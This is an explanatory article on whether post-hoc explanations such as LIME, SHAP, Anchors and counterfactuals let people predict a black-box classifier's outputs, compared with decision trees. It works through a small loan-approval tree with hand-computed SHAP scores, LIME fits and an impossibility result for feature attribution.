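# Can post-hoc explanations predict what a black-box model will do on new inputs? A comparison with decision trees

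## What it means to predict a classifier from its explanation

A classifier is a model that assigns each input to a class. A bank might use one to sort loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" based on features such as income, debts and repayment record. Some classifiers are small enough to print on a card, but others contain millions of numbers, and nobody can follow how they get from an applicant's details to a decision. Researchers have proposed making such decisions understandable either by building the classifier in a form that people can read or by leaving it as it is and computing an explanation afterwards.

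Suppose an applicant who earns £30,000 and has never missed a payment asks for a loan, and the bank refuses. If the bank's classifier is a decision tree, anyone with a copy can see why. A decision tree is a branching set of questions about the features, with a class at the end of every branch. Here the first question (the root) might be whether the applicant earns at least £45,000. A "no" leads straight to "refuse". A "yes" leads to a second question, whether the applicant has missed a payment in the past year, and the answer determines the class. The conditions that an input meets between the root and its final class (a leaf) form its decision path. This applicant's path has a single condition, an income below £45,000. The same tree also shows what the classifier would decide if this applicant earned £50,000, and what it would decide for any other applicant.

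Now suppose that the bank uses a black-box model, one whose computation is hidden or too large for a person to follow. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) applies the term both to a deep neural network, which is too complicated for anyone to comprehend, and to a commercial risk score, which may be opaque only because its owner keeps it secret. The applicant can then get only a post-hoc explanation, in which a separate procedure, run after training, accounts for the model's output. For a tree or a post-hoc explanation, the practical question is whether a reader can correctly predict how the classifier will treat a new application, including one that differs from the refused one by a few hundred pounds.

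### What the applicant receives

The form of a post-hoc explanation depends on the method. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the black box's outputs on samples around one input. The user gets a short list of features, each with a weight for or against the class. In the paper's medical example, sneezing and headache count towards a prediction of flu, and the absence of fatigue counts against it. For the refused applicant, income might carry a large weight towards refusal and the clean payment record a small weight against it.

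SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee (2017) presented in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, also gives every feature a number. The numbers add up to the difference between the model's output for this applicant (say, a probability of approval) and its average output. SHAP bases them on Shapley values, which come from a game theory rule for sharing a joint result among the players. LIME and SHAP both produce feature attributions, specifically local additive explanations, which are numbers for one input that the reader is meant to add up.

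An Anchor is a rule under which the model's output stays the same with a stated high probability, whatever the other features are. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) computes some for a model trained on loans from the Lending Club website, with a required probability of 95%. One of these rules is that the model predicts "bad loan" when the FICO score (a US credit rating) is 649 or below.

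A counterfactual explanation is a nearby input that receives a different class. The £30,000 applicant comes from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), where the explanation is that an income of £45,000 would have secured the loan. Wachter and colleagues wanted to help the person understand the decision, contest it, or learn what to change before applying again, not to convey the model's internal logic.

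### Simulatability as something to measure

The term "simulatable", for a model that a person can predict in their head, comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). In Lipton's strict sense, a person must be able to take the input and the model's parameters and, in reasonable time, work through every calculation that leads to the output. Not every decision tree meets this standard. Lipton points out that a tree's total size can grow much faster than the path from root to leaf, so a person might easily trace one applicant's path without understanding the whole tree. Lipton adds that a deep enough tree may be less transparent than a compact neural network.

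This definition fits a tree better than it fits a SHAP explanation, which contains no calculation to step through. Later researchers therefore focused on the result instead of the procedure, and simulatability now usually means how accurately a person can predict a model's outputs. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, supplied the tests. In forward simulation, people get an explanation and an input and must give the model's output, regardless of the true answer. If the bank's model refuses a person who would have repaid the loan, "refuse" is the correct response. Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted a test that depends only on the quality of the explanation, whether that explanation is the model itself or something computed afterwards, which makes it possible to test a tree and a list of scores in the same way.

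Counterfactual simulation concerns changes to a known case. In the original proposal, people see an explanation, an input and its output, and must say what to change to get a different output. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, reversed the task because that made it easier to run at scale. The experimenter changes one or more feature values (a perturbation), and the person predicts the new output. This is now the common version. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) applies it to models that answer questions about a text, keeping the text and replacing the question. The predictor sees the original case and the new question, and predicts the model's answer once without the explanation and once with it.

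Small changes to an input also matter in practice. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a defence lawyer whose client has received a risk score from a machine. The lawyer may want to check that the score is right for the client as described, and to argue about how much it would change if some detail were different. The detail may have been recorded incorrectly. Rudin notes that COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions, takes in more than 130 factors, so if typists err on 1% of entries, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake.

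### When the explanation gives away the answer

Forward simulation, as first described, is flawed because the explanation can reveal the output that people are asked to predict. A LIME explanation normally includes the model's predicted probability. Someone who reads "probability of refusal: 0.92" beside an application can correctly predict that the model will refuse it without having learned anything about lending. SHAP scores also reveal the output if the reader adds them to the average output, and a decision path ends in the predicted class.

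In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) tested something close to that slip of paper, an "explanation" that merely named the predicted class. They used a language model as the reader, and in one version they replaced the class names with neutral labels such as "Class_1". The "explanation" then beat all the other methods of its type, because it revealed which label stood for which class.

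An explanation can give away the answer and still be good. Most honest accounts of a refusal, for example, will show that it was a refusal. The 2020 paper *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability* estimates that explanations written by humans leak the answer about 85% of the time in one language dataset and 97% in another. It corrects for this by grouping explanations according to whether a reader could get the output from the explanation alone, measuring within each group how much they improve predictions over having no explanation, and averaging the gains.

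Hase and Bansal designed two tests in which people never see an explanation for the input they have to predict. In the forward test, people study 16 examples with the model's predictions but no explanations, then predict the model's output on new inputs. They then study the same examples with explanations and predict the same new inputs again. Any improvement has to come from something they carried over from the examples. In the counterfactual test, people see an explanation for the original input and predict the model's output on a perturbed version. Half the perturbations leave the class unchanged, so always answering "same as before" scores only 50%.

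People can also predict a model's output without the explanation if they know the subject. Most people can guess, for example, that a lender will turn down someone with no income. Hase and Bansal therefore balanced the cases so that the model was wrong as often as it was right, and a person who always gave the true answer would do no better than chance. They also made people answer every item, because a very narrow rule would look better than it is if people could skip the cases they felt unsure of.

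### Three questions that often pass for one

An explanation can describe a classifier correctly on the input it explains, describe it correctly on nearby inputs, and help a person predict the classifier's output on new inputs. These are separate properties, but people tend to use the word "faithful" without distinguishing them.

SHAP guarantees what Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, which means that the average output and the feature scores add up to the model's actual output at the explained input. This guarantee covers only the output at that input, and an explanation can reproduce a model's outputs while being wrong about how the model reaches them. Rudin gives the example of a model that predicts rearrest from age and criminal history and does not use race. Both features correlate with race in the data, so an explanation that cites race could match the predictions fairly well. Rudin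 believes that ProPublica made this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. A reader who accepted a racial explanation of a model that does not use race would wrongly expect changing only the race on the form to change the output.

The LIME paper says an explanation must agree with the model on inputs near the explained case. It adds that if the model is highly non-linear even close to that case, there may be no faithful linear explanation, though the software can estimate the fit and show it to the user. In a film review example from *Anchors*, LIME gave the word "not" a positive weight in a sentence calling a film "not bad". A reader who applied that weight to a sentence with "not good" would be misled.

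A counterfactual explanation gives the model's decision for one nearby input. Here, the model would approve the applicant at £45,000 with everything else held constant. What else the applicant can infer depends on how the software found that input. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, distinguish the closest input with a different class from any input with a different class, and note that practical search methods do not guarantee finding the closest. If £45,000 is the closest, then £44,000 still means refusal. If it is just one the search found, the model might approve or refuse the applicant at £44,000. The applicant can't be certain about £60,000 in either case, because the definition allows a complicated model to switch back to refusal.

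In *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin describe how people predict a model in terms of coverage (how often they think they can predict it), precision (how often they are then right) and effort. They object that linear explanations, including LIME's, don't show the user where the local region ends. The weights for the £30,000 applicant might be good for incomes between £28,000 and £33,000, but the list of weights doesn't include those limits, and a reader may well apply the weights at £50,000. To address this, they proposed anchors, which are rules that either apply to a case or do not.

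The clear boundary limits which inputs a reader can predict. Another Anchor from the lending model covers FICO scores from 649 to 699 combined with loans of $5,400 to $10,000, and predicts "good loan". If a borrower with a score of 660 asks for $12,000 instead of $9,000, the rule no longer applies and the reader has no basis for a prediction. Inside the boundary, the 95% is an average over sampled inputs, and the rule doesn't identify the exceptions.

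When a decision tree is itself the classifier, it is accurate for every input, and its conditions are the classifier's actual decision boundaries. The only open question is whether a person can use the tree to predict its output, and the answer may still be no. Lage, Chen and colleagues (2019) make this point in *Human Evaluation of Models Built for Interpretability* about sets of logical rules, another readable type of model, noting that 5,000 rules are much harder to simulate than five.

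### Two views of what to do about it

Lundberg and Lee observe that the most accurate models for large modern datasets are often ones that even experts struggle to interpret. They write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself, but a complex model can't serve as its own explanation, so users need a simpler approximation of it. Ribeiro and colleagues make a stronger claim for LIME, that it can faithfully explain the predictions of any classifier by approximating it locally. Such explanations are attractive because a bank can keep its most accurate model and still give an applicant a short list of reasons.

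Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make the fullest case for this approach in *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning*. They argue that requiring a readable model reduces flexibility, accuracy and usability. For example, the vocabulary needed to judge the sentiment of a sentence is too large for a short list of rules or a small tree to be accurate enough. Explanations that are separate from the model can also be adapted to the reader, and can keep the same format when the bank replaces its classifier. Readers' needs vary widely: they cite one user who found 41 rules overwhelming and another who worked through 29,050. They also acknowledge that local explanations of one model may be inconsistent with each other, and that a black box may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact explanation.

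Rudin argues that an explanation that matched the black box perfectly could replace it, so any explanation worth having separately must be wrong somewhere. If an explanation agrees with the model 90% of the time, it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a user who cannot tell which ones has no reason to trust it in the rest. Rudin would prefer to call these explanations "summaries of predictions". Rudin also disputes that interpretable models must be less accurate. On structured data with meaningful features, the difference is often insignificant, and three rules using only age and number of past crimes predicted rearrest as accurately as COMPAS. In a project on electrical grid failures in New York, algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, but interpreting the results and then reprocessing the data improved it significantly. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) restates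 Rudin's proposal that nobody should use a black box for a decision that deeply affects lives unless the deployer can prove that no interpretable model is similarly accurate.

The two sides disagree less about the facts than their rhetoric suggests. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge in the LIME paper that an explanation can rarely be completely faithful without being a complete description of the model. The two sides' claims about accuracy largely concern different data, with Ribeiro and colleagues relying on text, images and audio, and Rudin mainly on tables of meaningful features. Loan applications are tables of this kind, and Ribeiro and colleagues accept that readable models built on a few well-chosen features sometimes match black boxes. Rudin therefore seems to have the stronger argument about accuracy for loans.

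Their underlying disagreement is about whether a partial explanation is good enough to act on. Rudin's objection is strongest when the reader cannot tell where the explanation fails, a problem that Anchors partly address. Günther and colleagues suspect a problem more basic than presentation. They conjecture that a model has useful local explanations for all inputs only if it is already simple, and they prove a version of this for tabular data. If the conjecture holds, local explanations would be least dependable for the complex models that Lundberg and Lee designed them to explain.

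## A small loan model read as a decision path, as SHAP scores and as a LIME fit

A loan model with two features is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that a bank uses the following decision tree, with income and debt in thousands of pounds:

- If income is below 40, refuse.
- Otherwise, if debt is below 10, approve.
- Otherwise, approve if income is at least 60, and refuse if it is lower.

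The model outputs 1 for "approve" and 0 for "refuse". This tree is a good test case because it is small enough to read directly, so a reader can check anything they infer from SHAP or LIME against it. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) argue for tests of this kind in *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*. They see no reason to trust a method's explanation of a deep neural network if the method can't explain a simple model properly.

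SHAP also needs a reference population to compare the applicant with. Here it consists of six equally likely applicants, one for each combination of income (30, 50 or 70) and debt (5 or 15). The tree approves three of them (income 50 with debt 5, and income 70 with either debt), so the average output is 0.5.

### Computing the SHAP scores

For a model with M features, the SHAP score of feature j is

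φⱼ = Σ [ |S|! (M − |S| − 1)! / M! ] × [ v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of features that does not include j, and |S| is the number of features in S. The value v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S keep the applicant's values and the remaining features take values from members of the reference population. The formula therefore gives the change in average output when feature j is fixed at the applicant's value, averaged over all the orders in which the features could be fixed.

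This is the interventional version of SHAP, which the standard software uses. It fills in the missing features whether or not those values normally occur alongside the applicant's own. The alternative draws them only from people who resemble the applicant on the features in S. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Bloebaum, 2020) discusses the confusion over which distribution is right. *Explaining Individual Predictions When Features Are Dependent* (Aas, Jullum and Løland, 2019) warns that treating related features as independent can give very wrong explanations, even of a linear model. Income and debt are unrelated in the six-person population, so the choice doesn't matter here.

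Take an applicant with income 41 and debt 5. With nothing fixed, the average output is 0.5. Fixing income at 41 and drawing debt from the population gives one approval (at debt 5) and one refusal (at debt 15), so v(income) is also 0.5. Fixing debt at 5 and drawing income gives a refusal at 30 and approvals at 50 and 70, so v(debt) is 2/3. With both fixed, the output is 1. There are only two orders in which to fix two features, so each order has a weight of one half:

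Income: ½ × (0.5 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 2/3) = 1/6

Debt: ½ × (2/3 − 0.5) + ½ × (1 − 0.5) = 1/3

The scores add up to 0.5, the gap between this applicant's output and the average. Two features require only four values of v, but the number doubles with each extra feature, and Aas and colleagues put the practical limit for an exact calculation at about ten. Beyond that, software such as Kernel SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the scores from a sample of the sets.

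The applicant's income entered this calculation only through the tree's decisions at 41, and those decisions are the same at every income from 40 up to 60. Every applicant in that range with a debt below 10 therefore gets the same two scores. The same reasoning divides all possible applicants into six groups:

| Income | Debt | Decision | Income score | Debt score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 40 | Below 10 | Refuse | −7/12 | +1/12 |
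| Below 40 | 10 or more | Refuse | −5/12 | −1/12 |
| 40 to under 60 | Below 10 | Approve | +1/6 | +1/3 |
| 40 to under 60 | 10 or more | Refuse | −1/6 | −1/3 |
| 60 or more | Below 10 | Approve | +5/12 | +1/12 |
| 60 or more | 10 or more | Approve | +7/12 | −1/12 |

Two applicants both have a debt of 5, but one has an income of 41 and the other 59. The bank approves both, and their scores are identical, +1/6 for income and +1/3 for debt. If each loses 2 of income, the bank refuses the first, now at 39, but still approves the second, now at 57, and nobody could predict this difference from the scores.

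The same thing happens with a debt of 15. The bank refuses applicants with incomes of 41 and 59, again with identical explanations (−1/6 for income, −1/3 for debt). Earning 1 more would bring the second applicant's income to 60 and get them approved, but it would not change the decision for the first. Debt has the larger score in both cases, so an applicant with an income of 59 who took the scores as advice would start by paying off debt. The tree would approve either applicant once their debt was below 10, but the one earning 59 would have to pay off more than 5 to get there, when earning 1 more would have been enough.

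Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, found the same pattern in a model whose output depends on the second feature but switches from one expression to another when the first feature passes zero. With the second feature held at 2, the output is 8 on one side of zero and −4 on the other. They expected an explanation to give the first feature more weight close to this jump, but SHAP and the tabular version of LIME both gave it a constant score on each side, regardless of distance from the jump.

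### A contribution is not a rate of change

The SHAP scores accurately compare this applicant with other people. An income score of +1/6 means that, on average over the two orders, fixing income at 41 raised the output by 1/6 relative to the reference population. A rate of change would instead compare the applicant with the same applicant on a slightly different income. The SHAP formula includes that comparison only if the reference population happens to contain that person.

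Molnar makes this point in the *Shapley Values* chapter of his online textbook, where he explains that a positive score for a feature does not mean that increasing the feature would increase the prediction. His example of a statement that Shapley values can't support is almost exactly what a loan applicant would want to know, which is how many points their credit score would gain if they earned €300 more a year. He recommends showing the scores next to a plot of the model's output as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. For the applicant with income 41 and debt 5, the plotted output would be 0 up to an income of 40 and 1 from there on, so the plot alone would show how a change in income affects the decision.

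A SHAP score compares an applicant with a reference population, so it can change even when the applicant and the model stay the same. If the bank removes the two people with income 30 from the population, the average output rises to 3/4, and the applicant with income 41 and debt 5 now gets −1/8 for income and +3/8 for debt. Their income score has changed from positive to negative because the population no longer includes those poorer people. With either population, they would lose the loan if their income fell by 2. The textbook has a similar example with a model that predicts the sex of penguins. When the reference data contain every species, bill length is the largest factor pushing one male penguin's prediction towards female. When the data contain only its own species, body weight is the main reason for its low predicted probability of being female.

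The reference can also be a single applicant. If that applicant has income 39 and debt 5, the applicant on 41 scores 1 for income and 0 for debt, which is exactly the effect of the change from 39 to 41. Comparing the applicant on 59 with someone on 57 correctly gives 0 for both. So SHAP can describe the effect of a particular change if the bank chooses the reference to match it. But calculating these scores requires running the model at 39 and 57, so the bank could report those decisions instead.

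Ghalebikesabi and colleagues propose a compromise, Neighbourhood SHAP, which gives more weight to reference cases near the applicant. A crude version would compare the applicant with an income of 41 to people whose debt is 5 and whose incomes are spread evenly from 36 to 46. The tree approves 60% of them, so income would get a score of 0.4. For the applicant with an income of 59, the tree approves everyone in the equivalent group, from 54 to 64, so income would get a score of 0. These scores separate the two applicants, but they depend on the size of the neighbourhood, which somebody has to choose. As it widens, the scores approach ordinary SHAP scores, and as it shrinks, they all go to zero.

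### When the scores do give the effect of a change

In a linear model, each feature has a coefficient, and the output is the sum of each coefficient times its feature, plus a constant. Aas and colleagues show that with independent features the SHAP score of feature j is then

φⱼ = βⱼ × (xⱼ − mean of xⱼ)

where βⱼ is the coefficient. Suppose the bank replaces its tree with the formula 0.02 × income − 0.03 × debt − 0.2, and approves anyone who gets at least 0.5. In the reference population the mean income is 50 and the mean debt is 10. An applicant with income 41 and debt 5 gets −0.18 for income and +0.15 for debt, and an output of 0.47, just short of approval. Dividing −0.18 by the 9 that separates this income from the mean gives back the coefficient, 0.02. Each extra thousand of income therefore adds 0.02, and an income of 42.5 would secure the loan.

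This prediction is exact, but the applicant needs more than the score to make it. They must also know that the model is linear, and know either the coefficient or the mean income. Otherwise, a score of −0.18 could come from a small coefficient and an income far below average, or from a large coefficient and an income just below average. The score is also negative even though earning more would help the applicant. Someone with an income of exactly 50, the mean, would get a score of zero, but a change in income would affect their result as much as anyone else's.

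If the applicant can see scores for more than one income, a weaker condition than linearity is enough. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) covers additive models, in which the output is a sum of functions of one feature each. The functions can be curved or have steps. In an additive model, the SHAP score for income depends on income alone, so the difference between the scores at two incomes equals the change in output between them.

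The loan tree is not additive, because how much income matters depends on debt. In the table of scores, an income of 41 gets +1/6 with a debt of 5 and −1/6 with a debt of 15. Subtracting one income score from another can therefore give the wrong change in the decision. With a debt of 5, the decision stays the same when income passes 60, but the income score rises from +1/6 to +5/12 and the debt score falls by the same 1/4. The income score alone would wrongly suggest that 60 is an important threshold for this applicant. When income passes 40, the income score rises by 3/4 and the debt score by 1/4, though debt hasn't changed. The decision's jump from 0 to 1 is the sum of both changes.

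Günther and colleagues show this happening in a model that predicts heart disease. They plotted the SHAP scores of age for one patient and the 50 most similar patients, and the scores appeared to rise with age. But when they varied only that patient's age, the predicted risk fell as age rose. They propose adding an envelope to the plot. For each case in a region around the patient, the software varies age and records how the prediction changes, then draws the largest and smallest changes as the envelope. A doctor can read the plot as the approximate effect of age on the prediction only if the envelope is narrow. This seems a sensible addition, though the useful part comes from running the model on changed inputs, not from the SHAP scores.

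### Fitting LIME around the same applicants

LIME's local fit is closer in spirit to a rate of change. In the notation of Ribeiro and colleagues, f is the black box, x is the explained input, and g is the simple model. LIME chooses the g that minimises

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

The sum runs over sampled inputs z. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity, which in practice is a limit on the number of features. The weight π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the sample and the explained input grows, and the kernel width σ determines how quickly. (The full method gives g a simplified version of z, such as a list of which words are present, which matters below.)

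A simplified LIME fit is easy to calculate. It holds debt at 5, spreads the samples evenly over a window of incomes centred on the applicant, weights them equally, and fits a straight line to the tree's output. If the window extends h on either side of the applicant's income and the tree approves a share p of the window, the line passes through p at the applicant's income and has slope 3p(1 − p)/h. A reader would naturally predict "approve" wherever the line is above 0.5, so the income at which it crosses 0.5 is LIME's estimate of the threshold. The true threshold at a debt of 5 is 40. The last column below gives R², the share of the variation in the tree's output that the line accounts for.

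| Applicant's income | Window | Slope | Crosses 0.5 at | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 41 | ±0.5 | 0 | never | undefined |
| 41 | ±2 | 0.281 | 40.1 | 0.56 |
| 41 | ±10 | 0.074 | 40.3 | 0.74 |
| 41 | ±25 | 0.030 | 40.3 | 0.75 |
| 59 | ±10 | 0 | never | undefined |
| 59 | ±20 | 0.004 | −71 | 0.07 |
| 59 | ±25 | 0.013 | 29 | 0.32 |
| 59 | ±33 | 0.015 | 40.1 | 0.50 |
| 59 | ±50 | 0.013 | 44.2 | 0.64 |

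For the applicant with an income of 41, LIME places the threshold within about 0.3 of its true value with windows from ±2 to ±25, so a reader would correctly predict that an income of 39 leads to refusal. The SHAP scores did not support such a prediction. But a LIME window of ±0.5 contains only approvals, so the fitted line is flat and income appears not to matter, even though a drop in income of just over 1 would lead to refusal.

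The applicant on 59 is further from the threshold, and the results are much less stable. With a window of ±10 the line is again flat, which is correct for small changes in income, since none of them affects the decision. A window of ±20 includes a small share of refusals and puts the crossing at an income of minus 71. At ±25 the crossing is at 29, so a reader would predict approval for someone on 35, whom the tree refuses. A window of ±33 puts the crossing almost exactly at the threshold, but nobody would know to choose that window without already knowing the threshold.

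The slope is no more reliable as a rate of change. The tree's output jumps from 0 to 1 at one income and is flat everywhere else, but a slope of 0.074 for the applicant with an income of 41 would mean that each extra thousand adds about seven percentage points to the chance of approval. The slope depends mostly on the window's width, and falls by a factor of nine as the window widens from ±2 to ±25.

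The LIME line can also disagree with the model at the applicant's own income. The ±10 fit gives 0.55 at an income of 41, where the tree outputs 1. According to Aas and colleagues, SHAP explains how a prediction differs from the average over everybody, while LIME explains how it differs from an average over similar cases.

Reporting the quality of the fit, as Ribeiro and colleagues suggested, helps with the worst cases. With an R² of 0.07, nobody should trust a threshold of minus 71. But for the applicant on 41, the line in the ±0.5 window fits perfectly because the model's output doesn't change there, and it misses the threshold. For the applicant on 59, the ±50 window gives a better R² than the ±33 window but a worse threshold. A good fit shows that the line is accurate on average over the window, but not whether the window was the right size for the question.

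The slope can't have the wrong sign here, because the tree never turns someone down for earning more. It can when a model's output rises and falls as a feature increases. The *LIME* chapter of Molnar's textbook shows a curve for which LIME's slope at a single point is positive, negative or close to zero depending on the kernel width. Garreau and von Luxburg found a similar reversal in a model trained on wine data, where the weight on colour intensity was negative for some widths and positive for others. Molnar calls the choice of neighbourhood the biggest problem with LIME for tabular data, and his only advice is to try several widths and judge whether the explanations make sense. A loan applicant can't easily do this, because they receive only one explanation.

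### What the standard software does

The straight-line fit above makes LIME look better than its default settings would. According to the *lime package* documentation, the version for tables splits every continuous feature into four bins at the quartiles of the training data. The explanation then has a weight for "income between 35 and 50" instead of a weight per thousand pounds. Garreau and von Luxburg explain that binning is attractive because people find a range easier to understand than a bare statement that income matters.

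They also explain that the software creates each sample by picking a bin at random for each feature and drawing a value from within it. It records only whether each feature landed in the same bin as the applicant's, and fits the linear model to those yes-or-no answers. A sample's weight depends on how many of its features landed in a different bin, not on how far their values are from the applicant's. With the documented default width, a sample that shares none of the applicant's bins still counts 41% as much as one that shares them all, so the fit is less local than LIME's name suggests.

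Any two inputs in the same bins therefore get the same explanation, apart from random variation in the sampling, as Garreau and von Luxburg prove. Suppose the quartiles of income in the bank's records are 35, 50 and 65. Applicants with incomes of 39 and 41 then share a bin. If they have the same debt, their explanations are identical, even though the bank refuses one and approves the other.

The weights can be just as unhelpful. If debt is again held at 5 and the samples are spread evenly within each bin (the software actually uses a bell curve cut off at the edges), the weight on an applicant's income bin is the average output inside the bin minus the average output in the other three. Between 35 and 50, the tree approves two-thirds of the samples. It approves none in the bin below 35 and all in the two bins above 50, which also averages two-thirds, so the weight is zero. An applicant on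 41, who is closer to losing the loan than almost anyone, is therefore told that income makes no difference. The applicant on 59 could lose 19 and still be approved, yet income gets a weight of 0.44, because at this debt the tree approves everyone between 50 and 65 and only five-ninths of the samples elsewhere.

This zero is a coincidence of where the bins fall, but Garreau and von Luxburg found that such coincidences also occur with simpler models. They ran LIME on a linear function of ten features, all of which mattered. The weights were clearly different from zero with four bins per feature, but all close to zero with five. The explained input was near the middle of the data, so with an odd number of bins its own bin had about the same average as the rest.

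They found a different fault when they used LIME on decision trees. In one experiment, the tree's output was flat except for a raised area in one corner. At points far from that area, where small changes had no effect, LIME gave a feature a large positive weight because the points lined up with the area along one axis. Other results favour LIME. It gives a weight of zero to any feature that the model doesn't use, and its weights for a linear model are proportional to the true coefficients, except where the bins cancel them out. This could help an auditor find out whether the bank's model uses postcode, but it wouldn't tell an applicant what happens at 39.

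The bank can turn the bins off with a single setting. The software then fits its line to the actual incomes, as in the worked example, and the bank again has the problem of choosing a width. The software also draws its samples around the average of the training data unless the bank changes another setting to centre them on the applicant.

### Reading the decision path

The textbook chapter *Decision trees* describes a decision path as a list of conditions joined by "and". An applicant with income 41 and debt 5 and another with income 59 and debt 5 have the same path, "income is at least 40 and debt is below 10, so approve". Their SHAP scores are also identical, but the path includes the thresholds, so each applicant can compare them with their own figures. The first applicant's income is 1 above the threshold and the second's is 19 above. Both applicants' debts are 5 below the debt threshold.

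Unlike SHAP or LIME, the path also guarantees that everyone who meets all its conditions gets the same decision. The applicant with an income of 59 can therefore be certain that losing 2 won't change the decision, and neither will a pay rise for an applicant on 41.

The applicant with an income of 41 can see from the path that an income of 39 would fail the first condition. The path doesn't include the decision for people who fail it, so the applicant needs the tree's other branches to learn what it is. In this tree the bank refuses them, but with a different tree they could face other conditions and still be approved.

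The refused applicants, with incomes of 41 and 59, both have a debt of 15 and follow the path "income is at least 40, debt is at least 10, and income is below 60, so refuse". The applicant on 41 is 1 away from the threshold at 40, 5 from the one at 10, and 19 from the one at 60. Crossing the nearest threshold, at 40, makes no difference because the bank also refuses everyone below 40. The condition "income is at least 40" is therefore redundant here, a common defect of decision paths that a later section covers. Paying off more than 5 of debt or earning another 19 would each lead to approval, but the applicant can only learn this by following the branches of the tree that their own path didn't take. For the applicant on 59, the nearest threshold is the one at 60, and earning another 1 would lead to approval.

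Moving a feature past a cutoff in a decision tree can change the decision, but whether it does depends on the rest of the tree. Islam, Eberle and colleagues (2021), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence Approaches*, write that moving a feature to its cutoff will reverse the decision, but this does not always hold in their own example. Their tree predicts that a customer will default on a mortgage if their credit score is 748 or below and they are behind on payments. If a customer has a score of 740 and is up to date with payments, the tree already predicts "no default", and raising the score past 748 does not change that. Islam and colleagues are right that cutoffs are useful for "what if" questions, and they note that a slight change in the input can sharply change a tree's output.

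## Why SHAP and Integrated Gradients can fail to show the effect of a small change

In the loan example, two approved applicants with identical SHAP scores lost the same amount of income, and only one of them kept the loan. One small tree isn't enough to show whether this is a general problem with SHAP. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in 2024) proves that some attribution methods can fail to beat random guessing when a reader uses them to infer how a model behaves near an input. The proof covers every method that satisfies completeness and linearity, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a common method for explaining neural networks.

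### Completeness and linearity

Integrated Gradients needs a model with a smooth output, so that each feature has a slope (its gradient) at every input. The user chooses a reference input x′, such as an all-black image, and the method follows a straight line from there to the explained input x. It averages the slope for feature j along the line and multiplies the average by the distance that the feature travelled:

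IGⱼ = (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xⱼ (x′ + t(x − x′)) dt

Suppose a model with one feature computes f(x) = x², and we explain its output at x = 3 using a reference of 0. The slope rises from 0 to 6 between the reference and the input and averages 3, so the Integrated Gradients score is 3 × 3 = 9, which is also the difference between the outputs at 3 and 0. But the effect of a small change at 3 depends on the slope there, which is 6.

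Completeness, which Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy, means that the scores add up to the difference between the explained output and the average output over the reference population. For Integrated Gradients, the reference population can be a single input, as in the example.

Linearity concerns models that are sums. Suppose that a bank's credit score is one function of income plus another function of debt. The income score must then be whatever the method would give the income function on its own. For a model of this kind, the two properties together leave only one possible score for each feature:

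φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the reference population

SHAP and Integrated Gradients therefore agree on such a model if they use the same reference population. The formula does not depend on whether the function is rising or falling at the explained input.

### From a question to a test

Bilodeau and colleagues treat a question about the model as a hypothesis test. The reader sees the scores for one input and must decide, for example, whether raising income slightly would raise the output. Sensitivity is the probability that the reader answers "yes" when the output would rise, and specificity is the probability of "no" when it wouldn't. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models the reader might be facing.

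Sensitivity and specificity add up to 1 for any reader who ignores the scores and guesses. For example, a reader who says "yes" 70% of the time has a sensitivity of 0.7 and a specificity of 0.3. A useful explanation must therefore raise the sum above 1. Bilodeau and colleagues prove in Theorem 3.3 that no rule for reading the scores can do this when the method is complete and linear.

The theorem assumes that the question is local, so the reference population includes values outside the region that the reader is asking about. It also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with different behaviour further away. Neural networks easily meet this second condition. Linear models don't, because their behaviour near one input fixes their behaviour everywhere, so a reader who knows that a model is linear can get an exact answer from SHAP.

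### Changing the score without changing the behaviour nearby

The proof keeps the model fixed near the input and changes it far away until the attribution score takes any chosen value. In a small example, an applicant has an income of 50 (thousand pounds), and the reference population is four equally likely people with incomes of 20, 48, 52 and 80. The income part of the credit score is 0.5 at an income of 50. Between 45 and 55 it either rises or falls by 0.01 per thousand, and outside that range the bank can give it any shape.

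| Income part between 45 and 55 | Value at incomes of 20 and 80 | Average over the population | Score for income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | 0 at both | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Falls | 0 at both | 0.25 | +0.25 |
| Rises | 1 at both | 0.75 | −0.25 |
| Falls | 1 at both | 0.75 | −0.25 |

A score of +0.25 can come from a model whose prediction rises after a small increase in income or from one whose prediction falls. If the reader answers "rises" with probability q on seeing +0.25, sensitivity is at most q and specificity is at most 1 − q, so their sum can't exceed 1. The obvious rule, that a positive score means more income raises the prediction, is wrong in the second and third rows, so its worst-case sensitivity and specificity are both zero.

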